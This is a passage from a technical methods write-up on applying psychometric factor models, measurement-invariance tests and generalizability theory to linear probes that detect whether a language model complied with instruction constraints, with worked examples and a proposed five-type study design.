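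Fitting methods differ in how they treat irrelevant variation. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, by Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of activations within the classes. As *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) explains, this gives less weight to directions where activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. For example, suppose the means of two uncorrelated activations each differ by 1 between the classes, but one activation has a within-class variance of 1 and the other 100. Difference of means weights them equally, so the noisy one accounts for most of the variation in the score. LDA gives the noisy one a hundredth of the other's weight.

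Logistic regression adds little to LDA. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found the two directions nearly proportional on balanced data with well-separated classes, and they would be close to one indicator counted twice. That seems to clash with the low cosine similarities that Balp-Straffon and colleagues found between fitting methods. But cosine similarity is a bad guide here. The correlation between two probes' scores on the same activations is

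corr(s_A, s_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

with Σ now the covariance of all the test activations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) calls this the Mahalanobis cosine, and reports that its activations, with 8,192 numbers each, effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions. Two probes can disagree about thousands of directions in which nothing varies and still give almost identical scores. The correlation of the scores is therefore what matters when choosing indicators.

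Probes trained on different constraint types are the best source of indicators, because whatever a title probe and a lowercase probe share is less likely to be a feature of either constraint. But if the keyword probe is an indicator and keyword rules are also one of the groups, that probe will probably have its highest loading in its own group, and loadings will differ across groups because of the study's design. Training the indicators on types outside the comparison avoids this.

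None of the three sources removes shared error. The covariance formula λ_jλ_k assumes that two probes' errors are unrelated, but all the probes read the same activations. Suppose two probes each have a score of η + n + e, where η is the compliance signal, n is a shared signal for response length, and e is noise specific to the probe. If the parts are independent and each has variance 1, the scores correlate at 2/3, and half of that is due to length. Without the compliance signal they would still correlate at 1/2, and a factor analysis would find a fairly strong common factor that measures length.

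Errors can be correlated even between probes on different language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) covered 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. Errors were positively correlated in all of them for logistic probes and in 89% for difference-of-means probes. Probes on the same model have even more in common. A study can include indicators that don't come from activations, such as the model's own report of whether it complied, and can record obvious nuisance variables like length to account for them in the analysis.

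### Whole models as respondents

Another way to apply psychometrics is to treat each language model as a test-taker and each constraint as an item. This tests whether compliant behaviour is one ability, so that models that comply well with one type of constraint also comply well with others. It needs no activations.

The largest precedent concerns safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to eight benchmarks, which covered refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth. They used the two-parameter logistic model from item response theory, in which the probability that model m passes item j is

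P = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j))

The parameter θ_m is the model's ability. The difficulty b_j is the ability at which a model passes half the time, and the discrimination a_j is how sharply the pass rate rises around that point. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, a model of ability 0.5 passes 50% of the time and one of ability 1.5 passes 88% of the time.

Fitting this to each benchmark separately gave every model eight ability estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then factor-analysed these estimates for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They chose three and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their criteria supported two factors instead, and they treat only "at least two" as robust. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones, and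 a single safety score would hide this trade-off.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarise patterns and are not validated constructs. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor used a language model as the judge. The two on the contextual-harm factor were the only ones that used string matching, so that factor may partly reflect how the answers were scored. Factor names also vary between studies. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, helps to define truthfulness in their study but loads highly on an instruction-following factor in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025).

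Another difficulty is that 134 models is a small sample for thousands of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half and picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half. Those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

There is evidence that constraint types behave differently. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, overall accuracy fell by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Pass rates rose by 5.3 points on five types that require planning, such as word counts, and fell by 8.5 points on nine that require exact local form, such as avoiding commas. If compliance were one ability, a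 change in it would move every type in the same direction.

Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally make the contrast suspect. But he then used the same groups for four models from another family, Hunyuan, and all four improved on planning and got worse on precision. Longer answers explain much of the loss on precision, which shrank to about two points among pairs of answers of similar length.

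This evidence is about behaviour, so it doesn't settle what a probe measures. General training could raise compliance with every constraint together, producing one factor across models, even if each model used separate mechanisms for keywords and length limits. A model could also have one internal signal for "this response broke the rule" and still follow some rules much better than others.

One of Senthil Kumar's experiments bears on forecast probes. For constraints that passed in one reasoning mode and failed in the other, he copied prompt activations from the passing run into the failing one. At least one such patch restored compliance in 52% of the precision cases and 31% of the planning cases. The comparison is uneven because the passing run had reasoning on for planning and off for precision. Still, the result suggests that prompt activations determine more of the outcome for some constraint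 types than for others, so even the best possible forecast probe could be more accurate on some types than on others. Keeping reasoning off removes one source of this difference.

### Rules for the data

Every constraint type should appear with the same tasks, as in Heo and colleagues' experiment. Without this control, a classifier can predict the labels from the text alone. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports an example from a popular dataset for testing whether models notice evaluations. The dataset's two classes come from different sources, and a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993.

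Each constraint type also needs plenty of both compliant and violating responses. Violations are hard to collect for tone. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Llama-3.1-8B followed 99.9% of tone requests, so collecting 200 violations would take about 200,000 responses. All seven models in that study were above 99%. Compliance with the same benchmark's rule to use lists with dashes ranged from 7% to 99% across models. Experimenters can make a type harder by requiring more keywords, a narrower word-count range, or a tone at odds with the task. They shouldn't ask the model to break the rule, because it would then be following instructions when it violated the constraint.

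The responses should be written by the model being studied. A forecast probe requires the model's own responses, and a recognition probe given text from other sources could succeed by detecting who wrote it.

In a crossed design, each task recurs under every constraint type and wording. Splitting cases at random would put close copies of the test cases in the training set, so each task has to go entirely into one set, and so does each wording. *The Truth Was Never Gone* held out both tasks and wordings when it tested whether a probe could tell which of two instructions a prompt contained. The probe generalised to a fifth wording at layers 24 and 32, but at the shallower layers tested it had learned the specific wordings used in training.

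The invariance test must exclude every case used to train the probes. With 4,096 weights, a linear probe can usually separate 1,000 training cases perfectly, even when the labels are shuffled. Two probes that share training cases would then agree on those cases even if neither had learned a real signal.

Finally, the study needs the verifier's error rate for each type. Suppose that, for every type, compliant responses average 2 on a probe and violations average 0. Suppose also that the verifier makes no mistakes on one type, but 19% of the responses it marks as violations on a second type are actually compliant. The responses marked as violations will then average 0 for the first type and 0.38 for the second, so the probe will appear to score the second type higher even though it is invariant across types.

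In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a faulty JSON parser wrongly failed 1,051 responses, 19.2% of all failures on the JSON constraint. Correcting it would raise one model's compliance from 15% to 59%. Dong and colleagues found prompts in IFEval that no response can satisfy, including one that asks the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using commas. Verifiers built on language models also make errors. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) measured false-pass or false-fail rates of around 10% in the existing verifiers it used for comparison.

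The obvious way to check a verifier is to compare it with hand labels made without seeing its verdicts, but a small sample can miss a substantial error rate. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) checked 19 verifiers against 15 to 31 such labels each, and 18 of them matched every label. At the 95% confidence level, perfect agreement on 15 cases is still compatible with an error rate as high as 18%, compared with 3% for perfect agreement on 100 cases.

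People also disagree about tone. Two annotators in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* agreed with each other at 0.94 on the constraints that need judgement, and with the language-model judge at 0.82 and 0.83. Running the judge several times won't reveal this kind of error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated runs of one prompt measure the randomness of sampling, but not the error that comes from how the judge's instructions are phrased. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) offers another check. It rewrites a response without changing any of the correct labels, so if the judge's verdict changes, the judge must be wrong about one of the versions.

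### How many wordings each type needs

"Use at most 50 words" and "keep it under 51 words" impose the same limit. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) held the task, target and checker fixed and found that wording alone changed how often models complied and which model performed best. A study with one wording per constraint type therefore can't separate the effect of the type from the effect of its wording.

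Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics from the 1970s, deals with this problem by estimating how well a score obtained under one set of conditions would hold under others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The thing being compared is called the object of measurement, and the conditions that could have varied, such as the wording or the choice of test items, are called facets. An analysis divides the variance in scores into components for the object, each facet and their interactions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, distinguishes relative error, which can change the order of the objects, from absolute error, which also includes anything that shifts all scores up or down.

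Noël applied the theory to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested. Researchers build such a probe by averaging a model's activations on prompts that announce a test, then subtracting the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. They compare models by how well the probe separates new cases. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the tasks identical. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair.

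Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from the model. The reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

where k is the number of wordings and n the number of blocks of test items. The component σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw and σ²_mi are the variances of the interactions between model and wording and between model and items, and σ²_res is what remains. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018.

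Adding test items barely raises reliability, because only the last two terms shrink as n grows. If σ²_m is 1, Noël's results imply a σ²_mw of about 47, so even with unlimited items reliability is only 1/(1 + 47), or 0.021. Adding wordings while keeping the same items raises it towards a limit of 0.541. On these estimates, neither change alone reaches the conventional target of 0.80. Noël's figure of about nine wordings assumes that the models differ as much as published scores imply.

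The exact numbers come from four models, but repeating the analysis on two other model families gave the same pattern, with reliabilities between 0.012 and 0.263. Wording doesn't always matter this much. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which also used generalizability theory, the prompting strategy accounted for little variance compared with other sources. A study of compliance probes therefore has to measure the wording component in its own data.

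In such a study, the objects are constraint types, and each wording belongs to only one of them. Take two types with k wordings each and n responses per wording, all equally compliant. If σ_w is the standard deviation of the wording effects and σ_e that of the remaining noise, the difference between the types' average scores has a standard error of

√[2(σ_w²/k + σ_e²/(kn))]

If σ_w is 0.5, the standard error with one wording per type never falls below 0.71, however many responses the study collects. A true shift of half a point would be too small to detect reliably. An 80% chance of detecting it requires a standard error of about 0.18, which takes at least 16 wordings per type.

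### A design for five constraint types

The study below tests recognition in one model. A forecast study would use the same responses but apply probes at the end of the prompt, with a separate analysis.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, which fails about 19% of IFEval's constraints |
| Groups | Keywords, word limit, dash list, no commas, formal tone |
| Test cases | 200 tasks × 20 wordings × 5 types = 20,000 responses by the model |
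| Difficulty | A pilot sets each type to between 30% and 70% compliance, giving at least 1,200 cases of each outcome |
| Indicators | Six probes, each trained on a different type outside the five: title, all lowercase, sentence count, closing phrase, politeness, plain language |
| Training cases | 200 other tasks × 20 wordings for each probe |
| Reading point | The marker that ends the response, at one layer chosen on training data with held-out tasks and wordings |
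| Fitting method | The same for all six probes |
| Labels | Code for four groups; for tone, a judge with three phrasings of its instructions |
| Audit | 100 passes and 100 failures per group, labelled by hand without sight of the verdict |
| Also recorded | Response length, task, wording, and the model's own report of whether it complied |

Six probes supply 21 variances and covariances for estimating 12 unknowns, which leaves nine degrees of freedom for detecting shared errors. Two of the training types require a judge to score compliance, which makes the common factor less likely to reflect only what code can check. The researchers should fix and publish details such as which tokens they drop and how they handle line breaks. In Noël's data, choices of this kind accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

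Before any test of invariance, the researchers check each probe's AUROC on each of the five groups. Values near 0.5 are plausible, given Heo and colleagues' results on unseen constraint types. If most of the probes perform at chance, their scores contain too little compliance signal to compare, and the study ends as a failed transfer test.

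## Testing for the same structure and equal loadings

If most of the probes do better than chance on every constraint type, their scores can go into a factor model that covers all the types at once. For probe k and a constraint of type g, the model is

x_kg = τ_kg + λ_kg η + ε

This version of the earlier model has separate loadings and intercepts for each constraint type. Researchers test invariance by forcing some of these parameters to be equal across types and checking whether the model still fits the scores. No published study appears to have done this for compliance probes. The methods come from questionnaire research, and the closest precedents are personality tests given to language models.

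### What equal loadings require

If ψ_g is the variance of compliance within type g and the probes' errors are independent, probes j and k have the covariance

cov(x_jg, x_kg) = λ_jg λ_kg ψ_g

Configural invariance requires a single factor to account for all these covariances within each type, but the loadings can be any size. A configural model can therefore fit well even if the factor represents compliance when the constraints are keyword rules and fluency when they are tone requests.

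Metric invariance also requires λ_kg to be the same in every type. Only ψ_g can then differ, so the covariances in one type have to be a constant multiple of those in another. Suppose four probes have these loadings, and compliance has a variance of 1 in every type:

| Type | True loadings | Covariances between probes | Do equal loadings fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1, 1, 1, 1 | All six are 1 | Reference type |
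| Word limit | 1, 1, 1, 0.4 | Three are 1 and three are 0.4 | No |
| Tone | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | All six are 0.25 | Yes |

The word-limit covariances are not proportional to the keyword covariances, so the test can detect that the fourth probe has weakened there. The tone covariances are all a quarter of the keyword ones because every probe has become half as sensitive, but the metric model fits them perfectly by setting the variance of compliance to 0.25 instead. The test can detect only changes in the loadings relative to one another, so it misses a change that multiplies them all by the same factor.

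### Fixing the scale and counting degrees of freedom

Compliance has no natural unit. Doubling every η and halving every loading leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so researchers must choose a scale to estimate the model. In the configural model, they set the mean of η to 0 and its variance to 1 in every type. In the metric model, the loadings are equal across types, so η is measured in the reference type's unit everywhere and researchers can estimate its variance in the other types. The scalar model also makes the intercepts equal, so they can estimate the other types' means.

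Another common choice is to set one probe's loading to 1 in every constraint type. The overall fit is the same, but the wrong probes can look faulty. In the example, only the fourth probe changed. If researchers set its loading to 1, it looks stable, and the other three appear to have changed because their loadings are 1 for keywords and 2.5 for the word limit.

With four probes, each constraint type has 4 means, 4 variances and 6 covariances, so five types give 70 numbers. The degrees of freedom are 70 minus the number of estimated parameters.

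| Model | Equal across types | Estimated parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Number of factors and which probes load on them | 60 | 10 |
| Metric | The above and the loadings | 48 | 22 |
| Scalar | The above and the intercepts | 36 | 34 |

The configural model has 20 loadings, 20 intercepts and 20 error variances. The metric model replaces the 20 loadings with 4 and adds 4 variances of η. The scalar model then replaces the 20 intercepts with 4 and adds 4 means of η. For the six probes in the five-type design, the same count gives 45, 65 and 85 degrees of freedom. Recounting the degrees of freedom is an easy way to check that the software has fitted the intended model. *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* compared the numbers reported in published studies with recalculated ones.

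Each model is a special case of the one above it, so researchers fit them in this order. If one factor doesn't fit within each type, there is no point in comparing its loadings across types.

### Measuring the loss of fit

The usual fit statistic, χ², is the number of cases multiplied by a measure of how far the observed means, variances and covariances are from those the model implies. For a correct model, its average is close to the degrees of freedom. If the loadings are equal, moving from the configural to the metric model should raise χ² by about 12, and a rise above 21 is significant at the 5% level.

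In a large sample, this test rejects equal loadings over trivial differences. Suppose the loadings differ so slightly that the gap is 0.001 per case. This adds 0.4 to the expected rise in a sample of 400 responses, where nobody would notice it, but adds 20 in a sample of 20,000. Researchers therefore also look at indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a null model in which the probes are uncorrelated:

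CFI = 1 − (χ²_model − df_model) / (χ²_null − df_null)

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses the misfit per degree of freedom. For G groups and N cases in total, it is

RMSEA = √[G(χ² − df) / (df · N)]

A good fit has a CFI near 1 and an RMSEA near 0. Suppose a study with four probes, five types and 20,000 responses gives these results:

| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
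|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 40,030 | 30 | – | – |
| Configural | 110 | 10 | 0.9975 | 0.050 |
| Metric | 322 | 22 | 0.9925 | 0.058 |

χ² has risen by 212, so the significance test firmly rejects equal loadings. But the CFI has fallen by only 0.005 and the RMSEA has risen by only 0.008. By custom, researchers accept metric invariance if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015, so this study would pass. *Determinants of higher education teachers’ intention to use technology-based exams*, which applies these limits to a questionnaire, attributes them to Chen and gives a third, a rise of 0.030 in the standardised root mean square residual.

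### Why the customary limits may mislead

The limits come from simulations of questionnaire data. *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007) reports two simulation studies in which the change in fit depended partly on the pattern of differences between groups. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, a study of a depression questionnaire, notes that none of the simulations behind such limits had more than two groups. A typical application is also much smaller than a probe study. For example, Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, tested a 20-item questionnaire for invariance across gender, first-generation status and field of study, using answers from 382 students.

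Even in questionnaire research, the limits are not settled. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* reports that simulations with continuous scores have supported a stricter CFI limit of 0.002 as well as the usual 0.01. The fall of 0.005 in the example is within the usual limit but exceeds the stricter one.

The CFI limit also allows more misfit when the probes are more strongly correlated. With 20,000 responses and four probes that all correlate at 2/3, the null model's χ² exceeds its degrees of freedom by about 43,900. A limit of 0.01 then allows χ² to rise by about 440 beyond the added degrees of freedom. If the probes correlate at only 0.1, the limit allows a rise of about 11. A nuisance factor that affects all the probes, such as response length, raises their correlations and so makes the test less strict.

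The scores of a good compliance probe also differ from questionnaire scores in having two humps, one for violations and one for compliant responses. The usual p-values assume a single bell-shaped distribution, so they may be wrong. Researchers can instead resample the data to see how much χ² varies. They should resample whole tasks and wordings, because the 20,000 responses in the five-type design come from only 200 tasks and are not independent.

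Two-humped scores also make the results depend on how often the model complies. If compliant responses score D points higher than violations and a share p of responses comply, compliance contributes D²p(1 − p) to the covariance between two probes. With D = 2, this is 1.0 when half the responses comply, but only 0.19 when 95% do. If the probes also share a length signal with a variance of 1, compliance accounts for half of their covariance at 50% compliance but only 16% at 95%. At 95%, the "compliance factor" would therefore mostly measure length. The five-type design keeps every type between 30% and 70% compliance, so compliance's share of the covariance stays between 46% and 50%.

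Correlated errors can also make the configural model fail. If only two of the probes share a nuisance, they will correlate more strongly than one factor can explain. Researchers can add a parameter for the covariance between those two errors, which uses one degree of freedom per type. With four probes, each type has only two. A good fit also means little if researchers kept adding parameters until they got it, so it is better to choose the pairs in advance. In the five-type design, the politeness and plain-language probes are an obvious pair because both were trained on a judge's labels.

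A study can also work out limits for its own data. *Construct validation of HER-WELL*, a study of a wellness questionnaire, reports that universal limits generalise poorly across models that differ in number of items, strength of loadings or estimation method. It lists several alternatives, including simulations that match the study's conditions.

For probes, researchers could simulate many datasets with equal loadings, matching the study's sample sizes, compliance rates and two-peaked score distributions. They could set the limit at the CFI drop that only 5% of these datasets exceed. They could then simulate a difference they would care about, such as a loading 20% lower for one probe, to check that they would detect it with this limit.

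### What happened with personality tests

The personality tests given to language models failed before anyone could compare loadings across groups. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire that measures five traits. They had each model answer as 100 different personas to produce variation. They then fitted factor models to the answers and counted the fit as acceptable if the CFI was at least 0.95 and the RMSEA was at most 0.06.

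| Respondents | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three factors per trait | Cronbach's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The figures for the language models are averages over the five traits, from runs in which the model could see its earlier answers. With one factor per trait, the fit for GPT-4 is about as good as the fit for people, but neither is acceptable. Using three factors per trait, as the questionnaire's designers intended, brings the fit for the human data close to acceptable but makes the fit for GPT-4 much worse. No language model fitted acceptably in any version, so Sühr and colleagues did not go on to a multiple-group test.

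Their results also show that high agreement between indicators is poor evidence for a common factor. Cronbach's α measures how consistently a set of items vary together, and values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable. Llama 2 has the highest α in the table, but its answers fit the one-factor model worst. Scores from compliance probes could likewise be highly correlated without having the structure that a factor model assumes.

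For people's answers, the fit became acceptable or nearly so once the questionnaire's designers added a factor for agreeing with statements regardless of their content. The equivalent for probes would be to add a factor for length or fluency. Adding a factor doesn't work for every dataset, though. When Sühr and colleagues tried the agreement factor on language models' answers, the software could not find a solution.

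Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare individual loadings in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" should measure open-mindedness. Its loading is 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 repeated runs of GPT-4. Because the scores are standardised, the squared loading is the share of the item's variance that open-mindedness explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4. They conclude that the item can't measure GPT-4's personality.

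This comparison is weaker than a test of metric invariance, because standardised loadings also depend on how much the trait varies in each sample. Repeated runs of one model may vary much less in open-mindedness than 470 people do. If the runs had about an eighth of the people's variance, the same unstandardised loading and error variance would produce both standardised loadings. This difference in variance wouldn't explain why the item's loading on conscientiousness is 0.04 for people and −0.21 for GPT-4. Compliance also varies more in some constraint types than in others, so a probe study should compare unstandardised loadings.

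Questionnaires written for language models do somewhat better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 240 items, found five factors in one half of its runs and replicated them in the other. The factor model's overall fit still did not meet conventional thresholds.

The study counted a factor as replicated if Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine between two lists of loadings, was at least 0.95. This threshold would be too lenient for comparing probes. The keyword loadings (1, 1, 1, 1) and the word-limit loadings (1, 1, 1, 0.4) have a congruence of 0.956, so they would count as equivalent even though the fourth probe is 60% less sensitive for word limits than for keywords.

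### A simpler test when a verifier is available

Where a verifier has labelled the responses, researchers can compare loadings without a factor model. They set y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a failure and fit a regression to each probe's scores:

x = a_g + b_g·y

The intercept a_g is the average score of the violations, and it matters for whether equal scores mean equal compliance. The slope b_g is how much higher the compliant responses score on average. Suppose the average rises from 0.4 for violations to 2.4 for compliant responses on keywords, from 0.1 to 2.1 on word limits and from 0.9 to 1.5 on tone. The slopes are then 2.0, 2.0 and 0.6. With 1,200 violations and 1,200 compliant responses per constraint type, and a standard deviation of 1 within each group, each slope has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance can't explain the low slope for tone.

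This test needs only one probe, and it can detect the uniform loss of sensitivity that the metric model missed. It is also less affected by wording than a comparison of average scores is. If a wording raises the scores of compliant and violating responses equally, and both are equally common under that wording, the slope doesn't change.

But y is not the same thing as η, which is a matter of degree and stands for whatever the probes have in common. If η is compliance and the verifier makes no mistakes, then

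b_g = λ_g × (average η of passes − average η of failures)

Slopes can therefore differ even when the loadings are equal. Suppose that for both keywords and word limits, λ is 1 and passes have an average η of 1. If the keyword failures leave out nearly every required word, their average η might be −1, giving a slope of 2. If most word-limit failures miss by only a few words, their average η might be 0.4, giving a slope of 0.6. Recording how badly each response failed lets researchers compare violations of similar severity, at least within types that have a natural measure of severity.

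Verifier errors also flatten the slope. In the earlier example, where 19% of the marked violations were actually compliant, the slope falls from 2 to 1.62 even though the probe has not changed.

### What a loading means geometrically

A transferred probe uses the same direction w for every type. Its slope on a new type is w·δ, where δ is the average activation of the compliant cases minus that of the violating ones. The AUROC depends on both this slope and how widely the scores spread within each class.

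Suppose the activations of compliant and violating cases in the target type have Gaussian distributions with different means and the same covariance matrix Σ. The probe's scores in each class then have variance wᵀΣw. Take one compliant and one violating case at random and subtract the second score from the first. The difference has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

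AUROC = Φ( w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The direction with the highest AUROC is w* = Σ⁻¹δ, the one that linear discriminant analysis finds. Along it, the class means are D = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) standard deviations apart. The covariance-weighted (Mahalanobis) cosine between the transferred direction and the best one is

c = wᵀΣw* / √(wᵀΣw · w*ᵀΣw*)

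Since Σw* = δ, the numerator equals w·δ, and since w*ᵀΣw* = D², the denominator equals D√(wᵀΣw). So w·δ/√(wᵀΣw) = Dc, and

AUROC = Φ(Dc/√2)

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* gives an equivalent result in terms of the probe's signal-to-noise ratio, which equals Dc. The formula still holds when the two classes have different covariances, as long as Σ is their average.

| c | AUROC if D = 1 | AUROC if D = 2 | AUROC if D = 3 |
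|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

An AUROC of 0.76 can therefore come from the best possible direction in a constraint type with a weak signal (D = 1) or from a poorly aligned direction in a type with a stronger signal (D = 2).

AUROC can also differ between types even when the slopes are equal. If the slope is 2 in both types but the standard deviation within each class is 1 in one type and 2 in the other, the AUROCs are 0.92 and 0.76. Conversely, slopes of 2 and 1 both give an AUROC of 0.92 if the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. A lower AUROC on a new type is therefore not by itself evidence of a lower loading.

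As before, the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores, but Σ now describes only the variation within a class. So c is the correlation among responses that all comply or all violate. The correlation across both classes is higher than c when c is positive, because both scores rise with compliance. For example, it is 0.63 when D = 2, c = 0.5 and the classes are the same size. Anyone using the AUROC formula therefore needs the within-class correlation.

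The plain cosine ignores Σ, so it can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have within-class variances of 100 and 1:

| Direction of probe A | Direction of probe B | Plain cosine | Correlation of scores within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| (0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 0 |

The probes in the top row are perpendicular but give nearly the same scores, because the first activation accounts for almost all the variation. The probes in the bottom row point in almost the same direction but have uncorrelated scores.

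Good evidence shows that this matters in real models, although none of it comes from compliance probes. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* covered 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and standard language benchmarks. A linear fit on the weighted cosines explained at least 93% of the variation in transfer AUROC in every setting, while a fit on the plain cosines explained as little as 6%. The study used the covariance over both classes, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* had done, which makes the relationship nearly linear. On the language benchmarks, ignoring the correlations between activations and keeping only their variances reduced the variation explained from 94% to 0.2%.

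The same study reports values of D between 22 and 2,725, which are probably far too high. Even at 22, the two classes would practically never overlap. The study estimated D on the same half of the data that it used for training, and most of its datasets had fewer training cases than activations per token. With so few cases, some direction will separate the training cases with almost no spread within each class, however they are labelled. It is safer to train a probe on the target type, measure its AUROC on held-out cases, and calculate D = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC). An AUROC of 0.95 gives a D of 2.3.

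The same formula gives a rough value of c from published transfer results. If a probe trained on the target type has found the best direction, then

c = Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the transferred probe) / Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the probe trained on the target type)

Sadhu and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC of 0.728 on unseen sources, compared with 0.849 for probes trained on the source itself. Treating these means as one case gives a c of about 0.59. The true value is probably lower, because their probes used a difference of means, which is usually not the best direction.

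## Testing whether equal scores mean equal compliance

Even when loadings are equal, one constraint type can have higher scores than another at every level of compliance. Scalar invariance rules this out by requiring equal intercepts as well.

Suppose a probe's scores have these averages, with a standard deviation of 1 within each cell:

| Constraint type | Average for violations | Average for compliant responses |
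|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |

Compliant responses score 2 points higher than violations in both types, so the slopes are equal. The AUROC within each type is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it cannot detect the 2-point shift between the types. Because of the shift, an alarm that goes off for scores below 1 would miss 16% of the violations in type A and 84% of those in type B.

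### Why a pooled AUROC is hard to interpret

The shift does lower an AUROC computed over both types together. With equal numbers of responses in the four cells, a quarter of the pairs contain a compliant A response and a violating B response. Both groups have a mean score of 2, so the probe orders these pairs correctly only half the time. Another quarter contain a compliant B response and a violating A response, and the probe orders 99.8% of them correctly. In the remaining half, both responses have the same type, and it orders 92% correctly. The pooled AUROC is the average over all pairs, 0.84.

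That figure also depends on how often the model complies with each type. If it complies with 10% of the A prompts and 90% of the B prompts, the pooled AUROC of the same probe is 0.98. If the rates are reversed, it is 0.58.

A probe can also have a good pooled AUROC without detecting compliance. In the earlier example with compliance rates of 90% and 10%, a score that depended only on the type had a pooled AUROC of 0.90. If noise gives that score a standard deviation of 1 around means of 2 for the easy type and 0 for the hard type, the pooled AUROC is 0.84, matching the shifted probe.

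| Probe | Compliance rates | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects compliance, but scores type B 2 points higher | 50% and 50% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Detects only the type | 90% and 10% | 0.84 | 0.50 |

A study therefore needs to report the AUROC within each constraint type, along with the average scores of violations and of compliant responses, because the averages reveal both faults.

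### Equal intercepts in the factor model

The scalar model described earlier makes the intercepts equal across types, so a shifted intercept can worsen its fit. Suppose there are four probes, all with loadings of 1, and the language model complies equally well with keyword rules and word limits. If one probe scores word limits 2 points too high, the average scores of the four probes differ between the types by 0, 0, 0 and 2. No single difference in compliance can explain these differences, so the fit gets worse. But if all four probes score word limits 2 points too high, the scalar model still fits perfectly. It treats the shift as a difference in compliance, so its estimate of average compliance with word limits is 2 units too high.

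Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain the general problem. In their model, the log-odds that someone with trait level θ gives a positive answer to item j are

a_j θ + d_j + δ_j

where a_j is the item's discrimination, d_j is its intercept in the reference group, and δ_j is how far the intercept differs in the group under study. Adding c to everyone's θ in that group and subtracting a_j c from each δ_j leaves every answer equally likely. The answers alone therefore can't show whether the group has more of the trait or the items favour it.

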